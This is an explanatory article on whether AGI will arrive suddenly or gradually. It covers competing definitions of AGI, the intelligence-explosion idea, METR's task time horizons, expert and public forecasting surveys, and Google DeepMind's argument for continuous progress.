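# AGI as a sudden break or a gradual change: how films, the news and politicians portray it, what experts expect, and what this does to policy

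## What do "sudden break" and "gradual change" mean when people speak of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, roughly the work a person can do by reading, thinking, writing and using a computer. The leading AI companies treat it as their goal, and some government strategies already mention it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a stronger term, "superintelligence", for machines that greatly outperform people in virtually every domain of interest.

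The two common pictures of how AGI might arrive differ over whether there is an identifiable moment when it happens. A "sudden break" is a single event, such as somebody switching on a machine. In the other picture, usually called "gradual change", AGI is one point in a long series of improvements, and nobody can name the decisive moment. That label is a little misleading, because gradual change can be extremely fast. A car that reaches motorway speed in three seconds still passes through every speed on the way.

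### Why no definition supplies a date

People don't agree on what would count as AGI, so they can't agree on what date it would arrive. Most definitions are based on what AI does to the world, how it works inside, or how it performs on tests.

The best-known definition of AGI by its effect on the world is in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Suppose AI systems did 49 per cent of valuable work better than people in one year and 51 per cent in the next. Nobody would notice when they passed half, and economists would dispute the count for years. OpenAI and Microsoft needed a firmer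 definition for a contract. According to the newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, which relies on reporting by The Information, they settled on systems that can reach $100 billion in profits. An accountant could put a date to that, but the date would depend on sales, and the engineers might have finished the system long before.

Other definitions depend on a system's inner workings. Ben Goertzel, who helped coin and popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems. No instrument measures self-understanding, so no laboratory could announce the day a system acquired it. Researchers at Google DeepMind left inner processes out of their own definition for a similar reason. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), they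 thought too little was known about the mechanisms inside many AI systems to base a criterion on them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that "intelligence", like "health", both describes something and praises it, so every definition of AGI involves a choice about which abilities are worth having. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that, to qualify as AGI, a machine should have to walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Anyone who accepts his test will expect a different date from someone who counts only desk work, and no experiment will settle which of them has the right concept. Forecasts can also depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

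Tests look more promising because a system gets its score on a particular date. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI based on tests. They split general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted psychologists' tests for people to each one. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57. This measures progress as a rising score, and the researchers themselves chose the threshold for AGI. They also found that the systems' abilities were very uneven, with critical weaknesses in long-term memory. If a system were far above human level in nine domains but fell short in the tenth, people looking at the same scores would disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

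High test scores don't necessarily carry over into work, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of test results.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year it was reached. *agi (disambiguation)* predicts that a company will declare that it has reached AGI, people will argue online over whether it counts, and the world will otherwise look much as it did the day before.

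The case against an obvious arrival date, though, depends partly on capabilities growing gradually, so that AI systems meet the various definitions of AGI one at a time. If a system went in one step from well below every definition's threshold to well above them all, everyone could agree on the date, whichever definition they preferred.

### Timing, jumps and the pace of social change

Someone who asks whether AGI will come suddenly may be asking when it will come, whether AI capability will jump above its earlier trend, or how fast society will change. People often confuse these questions, but answering one may not settle the others.

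Timing refers only to when AGI arrives. AGI in 2028 would surprise anyone who expected it in 2060, but the progress would still have been gradual if each model had been a little better than the one before.

The technical word for a jump is "discontinuity", meaning a rise in capability well above the earlier trend. Identifying one therefore requires knowing the trend. If some measure of AI performance has doubled every few months for years, one more doubling on schedule is not a discontinuity, even if the new system looks impressive in a demonstration. It would be a discontinuity if performance doubled four times in the period it usually takes to double once.

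Social change depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, firms build it into products and working routines. Finally, it begins to affect productivity, employment or national security. The gaps between these stages can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI. Software spreads over networks that already exist, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment.

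Some apparent disagreements disappear once these questions are separated. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on the labour market until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. Both predictions are also compatible with smooth technical progress. Each year's models could improve on the last about as much as expected, until in 2030 one of them passes whatever test people have agreed on. Hospitals, courts and firms could then spend fifteen years working out who is liable for its mistakes, which jobs to redesign and whether to trust it. AGI would then arrive early and without a jump, but society would change slowly. The reverse is equally coherent. After decades of stagnation, a single discovery in 2060 could lift AI far above its trend and reach every office within months over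 infrastructure that is already in place.

Even careful writers group these questions together. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) offers five tests of whether AI is still following the path of earlier technologies or has broken away from it. One is whether simple trends still predict how well models perform. Another is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Both are sensible checks, but they could easily give opposite results, since AI can improve predictably and still fast enough to overwhelm a school system.

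### From the "intelligence explosion" to the singularity

The idea of a single turning point is older than the term AGI. The British statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good wanted such a machine built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building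 one early.

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. His argument gives the order of events but not how long each round of design takes, so it is consistent with an explosion that lasts a weekend or one that lasts half a century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and made the word "singularity" popular. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops behaving normally, for instance by becoming infinite. Vinge saw intelligence beyond the human level as the essential feature of the technological singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be only an excess of technology that society never properly absorbed.

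Ordinary exponential growth has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every year simply keeps doubling every year. A singularity in the strict sense requires the doublings to speed up. If the first takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, and the curve goes to infinity as the two years end. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No physical process could follow it all the way, but it is a reasonable approximation of Good's loop if each generation of machines shortened the work on the next.

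The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he predicted it would happen in 2045. He reached that date, the most famous one for a sudden break, by assuming that computing would continue its steady exponential growth.

People still use this vocabulary, but with much nearer dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine adds that many premises behind such views remain hotly contested. AI companies now discuss recursive self-improvement as something to monitor. In *Research acceleration*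 (2026), OpenAI argues that AI laboratories should have to track and publish indicators of it. Good deduced his explosion from a definition, but the present-day versions are claims about how fast AI is improving, which measurements can support or undermine.

### How a smooth trend can feel sudden

The most widely cited of those curves is METR's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. An eight-hour horizon therefore describes how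 difficult a task the AI can complete, and the AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

The time horizons of AI models have been doubling faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about 197 days over the whole record and about 131 days for models since 2023. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or some 110 days, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a plain exponential fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 far better than a hyperbolic curve. The doubling time has since shortened, so growth is now faster than that exponential. This acceleration matters to anyone watching for an intelligence explosion, but it is not a sudden jump.

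If the November rate stays fixed, a system that starts with a horizon of one hour will have a horizon of 2^(*t*/3.6) hours after *t* months.

| Months from the start | Time horizon | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – |
| 3.6 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 7.2 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 10.8 | 8 hours | 4 hours |

Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, or 10.8 months. Each doubling takes 3.6 months, but the last doubling, from half a working day to a full one, adds four of the seven hours gained.

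A programmer might try such a system in early January on a job that would take her a whole day, and find that it usually fails. When she tries again in late November, the new version succeeds about half the time. Because she saw nothing in between, she would naturally date the change to the week of her second try. A legislator who heard expert testimony in January and votes on a bill in November is in the same position. He remembers a tool for hour-long chores and is now regulating one that can take on a day's work.

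Neither of them can tell a smooth rise from a leap, because a straight line, an exponential and a single step in October can all pass through the same two points. They would need measurements from in between to tell which it was. The legislator is also likely to be surprised again. After seeing the horizon grow by seven hours in 10.8 months, he may expect it to grow by another seven, to 15 hours, by the following autumn. If the doubling time stayed the same, it would reach 64 hours.

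The example overstates what AI could do in a real office. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are less messy than most work and come mainly from software, and the people it compares AI with are more like new hires than people who know the project. The models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work, and slower growth, than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

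OpenAI's figures support him on how capable the agents are. In October they completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, just under half, whereas Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. But the agents had improved quickly. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October, which was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long.

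Even people who watch the curve month by month can still feel that a sudden break has happened. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at around 16 hours, and alarm spread on social media. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50 per cent success rate on software tasks is a low bar and that the model was not far off trend on a broader index of capabilities. METR itself posted a notice with the new result that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tasks were no longer hard enough.

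## Do experts and the public expect AGI to arrive suddenly?

People who post about a METR chart are a small and unusual group, so their alarm in May 2026 is a poor guide to what most experts or citizens expect. Surveys cover a broader range of people, but nearly all of them are about when AGI will arrive or how much it will matter. Few researchers have asked whether it will arrive suddenly, and those few have asked specialists, not the public.

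### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. It excludes only tasks like jury service, where being human is itself the qualification.

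Most of the questions were about dates, but in a few, respondents had to suppose that such machines already existed and judge what would follow. One of these presented the argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents estimated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. In two others, they estimated the chance of particular outcomes two and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence.

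| What respondents judged | Period | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| The argument that AI-driven research makes technological progress more than ten times faster | Under 5 years | "Even chance" (41–60%) |
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 2 years | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 30 years | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people in all professions | 2 years | 10% |
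| AI vastly better than people in all professions | 30 years | 60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought it a substantial possibility. That seems fair, since the typical respondent expected a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of human-level machines, but probably not within two. Still, a one-in-ten chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years is high for something so consequential. The "even chance" answer is harder to interpret. The argument is conditional, so a respondent could accept it and still expect people to do much of the research for decades. "Even chance" was also the middle of the scale, which people without a firm view may choose by default.

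AI researchers' opinions about how abruptly AGI will arrive hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. The medians were the same in both years, except that the last figure in the table rose from 50 to 60 per cent. But respondents came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner. The year by which they gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047, and almost all of that shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

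However, the questions cover only what happens after machines can do everything, not how they reach that point. A researcher who expects twenty years of steady gains and one who expects a sudden leap within a single week could give the same answers about the two years that follow. The nearest thing to evidence about the approach is a question about the past. Asked about the AI area they had worked in longest, 60 per cent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17 per cent said it had been faster in the first. So most of them had already seen progress accelerate, which is different from seeing it jump.

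METR (2025) published forecasts of something closer to a sudden break. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that by 2029 effective compute would be growing three times as fast as before. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power, and if it grew three times as fast, improvements that used to take three years would take one. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent.

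Fifteen months later, according to Mother Jones, METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was already going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with it. The comparison is loose because the later estimate rests on scores in well-specified tests and concerns a single company, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it would help competitors. But if METR is even approximately right, the 8 per cent chance that the 2025 forecasters gave to a threefold acceleration by 2029 now looks low.

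### A gradual path, then disagreement

A median can't show how an individual researcher reconciles the gradual and sudden pictures. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closer, using interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits, a startup and other technology companies. Under the interviewers' definition, an intelligence explosion no longer needs people past a certain point.

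Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described a similar gradual route to automated AI research. AI would first speed up researchers' programming, then handle parts of a project while people chose the direction, and eventually run whole research cycles by itself. Predictions diverged after that, with academics more doubtful about explosive growth than staff of the frontier laboratories. Yet all but two interviewees were willing to discuss, or at least speculate about, an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, though they disagreed about its date and speed.

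Field and colleagues chose an account by a research scientist at a frontier company to represent the consensus on a gradual route to AGI. The same scientist defended the word "singularity", saying "I view it as an event horizon", meaning a boundary past which he or she could not see. This researcher saw no contradiction between a gradual approach to AGI and the possibility of sudden change afterwards.

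The interviews also suggest how the same events could look gradual to some people and sudden to others. Of the twenty interviewees who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep them internal, their staff might watch the models improve week by week while everyone else saw nothing until a product launch, a leak or a government announcement.

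The finding that 68 per cent expect a gradual path can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found some candidates by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or the recommendations of earlier interviewees. The division between academics and laboratory staff is also based on only about two dozen people.

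A larger group shows no such division. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, began with 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between these professions' forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 (7.8 per cent), about what chance would produce. Both findings may be right. LEAP asked about concrete quantities, such as how many working hours will involve AI in 2030, and people who agree on those can still disagree about what happens once AI does its own research. Also, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI firms, so the panel may contain too few of the people whom Field and colleagues found to be different.

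### Expert forecasts of the date

There are many estimates of when AGI will arrive, but they differ by decades. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer round of Grace and colleagues' survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that researchers answered in December 2024, that about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and that the results came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts thinks that staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds its respondents.

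The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In February 2026, 59 people gave dates ahead of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field that works on risks to human survival.

| Who answered | What AI must be able to do | Year with even odds |
|---|---|---|
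| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

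LEAP, in the last row, gives the latest date, which is surprising because its definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks. The date is later partly because LEAP's system must be commercially available and most of the panel must agree that AGI exists. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, whereas AI Impacts surveys only people who publish AI research.

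The 2050 median in that row also applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" gives a slightly early date. The median LEAP expert put the chance of that agreement at 80 per cent. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). Her overall chance would reach 50 per cent in the year by which 62.5 per cent of the conditional probability has accumulated (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put 75 per cent of it before 2065, so a straight line from 50 per cent in 2050 to 75 per cent in 2065 puts that year at about 2057.

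The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as the forecaster's expertise. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which there would be a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked for the probability at each. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with experts' tendency to be optimistic about their own field.

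The sample of safety leaders has an obvious selection bias. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to devote a career to its dangers, and people who worry mainly about present-day AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The leaders' answers are therefore good evidence of what this community believes but weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. The middle half of their dates fell between 2031 and 2036, a very narrow range for this subject. Some added that robots were the limiting factor and that they would give earlier dates for office work alone. Their answers don't address whether AGI will arrive suddenly.

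A wide range of dates is also not a forecast of gradual change. LEAP's experts put a quarter of their conditional probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. The 26 years between those dates reflect uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, not the length of a transition. Someone who was certain that AGI would arrive overnight, but had no idea in which year, would give the same kind of answer.

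### The forecasters who expect an explosion soon

The AI Futures Project is the best-known group to forecast both an early date and a steep rise. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every contributor judged it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development a great deal. Before the update, the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. In the update, contributors also gave chances of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

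Together, the two forecasts leave very little time between AI that can take over AI research and AI that outdoes experts at nearly everything. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance to a similar outcome, vastly superhuman AI within two years of human-level machines. The definitions don't match, but the forecasts clearly describe a faster change than the median respondent thought likely.

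These forecasts have changed quickly. In January 2026 the project's Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive before 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after 2195. The main reason for the revision was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on evidence like METR's work at Anthropic, which outsiders can't fully check. Mother Jones describes the people making such predictions as a small world, and reports that even within it most think extreme dangers are a few years away, not a few months.

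People well outside that world also take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that automating AI research could set one off, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*, and urges governments to act. Its signatories include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. However, the warning doesn't amount to a forecast that an explosion is likely, and the signatories aren't a representative sample of experts.

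A small survey from October 2026 by the news site Cybernews had different results. It questioned 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, and defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. The article also reports that 26.2 per cent said AI was already capable of recursive self-improvement.

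If 22 per cent of these specialists think that AGI is here and most of their colleagues disagree, then whatever has arrived so far was not an unmistakable event. The same is true of self-improvement, since a quarter of the researchers believe that the loop has started and the others are evidently not convinced. With only 103 respondents the percentages are rough, but the conclusion would hold even if the true share who think AGI is here were half of that 22 per cent.

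Of the same researchers, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. This agrees with an older result from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. For a report published in March 2025, an AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76 per cent considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. These answers are about how AGI might be reached, though journalists and commentators often take them as scepticism about a sudden break. Someone who thinks AGI requires an undiscovered idea may expect a long delay, but she has less reason than most to expect a smooth arrival, since a new idea might raise AI's abilities well above the previous trend.

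### How a share of votes became a probability

LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, included a question that seemed to be directly about the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In "rapid progress", AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. In "slow progress", it is a useful assistant but does not transform society. "Moderate progress" lies in between. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent.

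The institute asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made. Two outside readers noticed that the experts were therefore predicting a vote rather than giving the probability of each scenario. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. She would answer 34 per cent if she gave the average share she expects (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10), or 10 per cent if she gave the most likely share. Neither number is her 30 per cent, and a reader who sees only her answer can't work out what probability she had in mind.

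The institute asked indirectly because it wants to score its panel's accuracy, and in 2030 there may be no agreed fact about whether progress was "rapid", but there will be a vote to count. It still accepted the criticism of its wording. The corrected report states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to say that the world best matches the rapid scenario. The correction did not change the answers, however, and at least one participant admitted misreading the question. Others probably did too, because the description of the scenarios ran to several pages.

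One of the critics also objected that none of the scenarios suited people who expected less progress than the slow one described. Even in that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute replied that people who expected slower progress could still choose the slow scenario as the "best match", and that some panellists thought it had already come true.

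Even without these problems, the question would have measured only how far respondents expected AI to have progressed by a certain date, not how suddenly. Steady progress to the rapid scenario and a sudden jump to it in December 2030 would both count as "rapid".

### Two opposite gaps between experts and the public

LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the American public. Most are people who took an especially active part in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the national population. In the first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71 per cent of the comparisons and more in 21 per cent. For example, the public expected AI to assist with 10 per cent of American working hours in 2030, while the experts expected 18 per cent.

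The same pattern appears in forecasts of AI's importance. LEAP uses a scale from the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. In Wave 8 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its first-wave question about where AI would stand in 2040. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, just above electricity, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, and remained just above credit cards.

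The public also expects capabilities to arrive later. Wave 8 respondents forecast when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute published no forecast of AGI itself from the public. Its next two waves covered harms, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and gains, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

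In two older American surveys, by contrast, the public expected AGI sooner than AI researchers did. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a think tank, asked US adults about AGI in its survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). The median answer was that AGI was two years away. At the time, AI researchers gave even odds that AGI, by their own, very demanding definition, would arrive by 2047. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey of 2,000 American adults in 2019. Their median respondent saw a 54 per cent chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061.

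The public may expect AGI sooner than experts do but also expect less from it. Someone who takes "AGI" to mean a much better chatbot can reasonably expect it within two years and also rank its impact with that of credit cards. The older surveys measured timing, while much of LEAP measures impact and use, so the same person could predict both an early date and a modest effect.

That doesn't account for the 2037 answer, which is also about timing. Definitions probably explain much of the rest. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public about almost all tasks and compared machines with a median worker, while the researchers had to imagine machines that beat people at every task and cost less, so the answers differ partly because the questions did. In LEAP, both groups forecast the same defined quantity, which makes it the fairer comparison. Saying that AGI is two years away is much easier than naming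 the year in which a model will succeed at 80 per cent of day-long software tasks, and the more specific question may lead people to think about obstacles.

The surveys also differ in whom they asked and when. Members of the public who take part in forecasting research year after year are not typical, even after the institute has weighted them by age or region. The AIMS survey came soon after ChatGPT made AI widely discussed, and its two-year forecast expired in 2025 without any event that the public recognised as AGI. Some people may have become more cautious as a result. Meanwhile, experts moved their forecasts earlier, which closed part of the old gap. Nobody has asked comparable samples the same questions across these years, so how much each cause contributed is a guess.

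Forecasts of economic growth suggest that neither experts nor the public expect society to change overnight. In results published in March 2026, the median member of each of five groups (economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public) expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual American growth of only 2.5 per cent, about half a point above the usual medium-term official forecasts. When the experts were asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks, they raised their growth forecast to around 4 per cent, which would be unusually fast but not unprecedented.

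### What nobody has asked the public

None of these results shows whether the public expects a sudden break. AIMS and the survey by Zhang and Dafoe asked about timing, and LEAP's published comparisons concern dates, quantities and importance. A person who told AIMS that AGI was two years away might have pictured a machine waking up in a laboratory, or just the next few versions of ChatGPT. A person who ranks AI with credit cards in importance might still expect it to arrive suddenly. No direct measurement supports claims that the public believes in a single dramatic moment, or that films taught people to believe in one.

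The missing question would not be hard to write. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what would happen within two years of human-level machines, and pollsters could ask the public a plainer version. It would also help to ask whether people think they would notice the day AGI arrived, and whether they expect next year's AI to be a little or a lot better than this year's.

The surveys do give a hint about who is likely to be taken by surprise. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. In Wave 8 of LEAP, the public's median guess for the longest task that any AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026 was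 three hours. METR reported a model at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

If the experts are right about eight-hour tasks, AI will reach that milestone seven years before the public expects, and this may feel sudden even if progress is gradual.

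## What are the arguments for gradual progress and for a sudden jump?

Surveys show what people expect, but not whether their reasons are good. Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, has made the most detailed argument for gradual progress. That argument leaves more room for a sudden break than the word "gradual" suggests.

### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to keep AGI from doing severe harm. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. If a laboratory's research effort grew tenfold in a month, its AI could improve enormously in that month and the assumption would still hold.

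Safety researchers need progress to be fairly gradual because they can test their methods only on systems that already exist. When each system is slightly more capable than the last, they can find a flaw while it is still minor. If a company went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, Shah and colleagues think it would very probably have overlooked some major problem. Researchers can tolerate an occasional surprise if it is confined to a narrow skill and the model doesn't go straight from useless to reliable. A model that suddenly excelled at finding software flaws, for instance, might still plan too badly to carry out an attack.

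Part of the case for gradual progress is that thousands of people work on AI, most of them on small parts of the problem. A breakthrough in one part leaves the others as bottlenecks if the parts depend on one another. If the parts can replace one another, progress is the sum of many contributions, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out. For example, if a hundred teams contribute equally and independently, and each team's yearly progress typically differs from its average by 50 per cent, their combined progress would typically differ from its average by only 5 per cent. This is because the relative deviation of *n* independent contributions shrinks by a factor of √*n*, which here is 10. Real teams copy each other's ideas and buy the same chips, so the true reduction would be smaller.

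History partly supports this argument. Katja Grace, who leads the large surveys of AI researchers, searched with colleagues for sudden leaps in quantities that people were trying hard to improve. They found several leaps that each equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. But they had searched widely to find them, and Grace concluded that such a leap in AI was fairly unlikely. This record is less useful if researchers abandon the current approach to AI for a fundamentally different one, and Shah and colleagues accept that they would then have to rethink their plan. That is a large exception, since many specialists believe AGI still requires a breakthrough.

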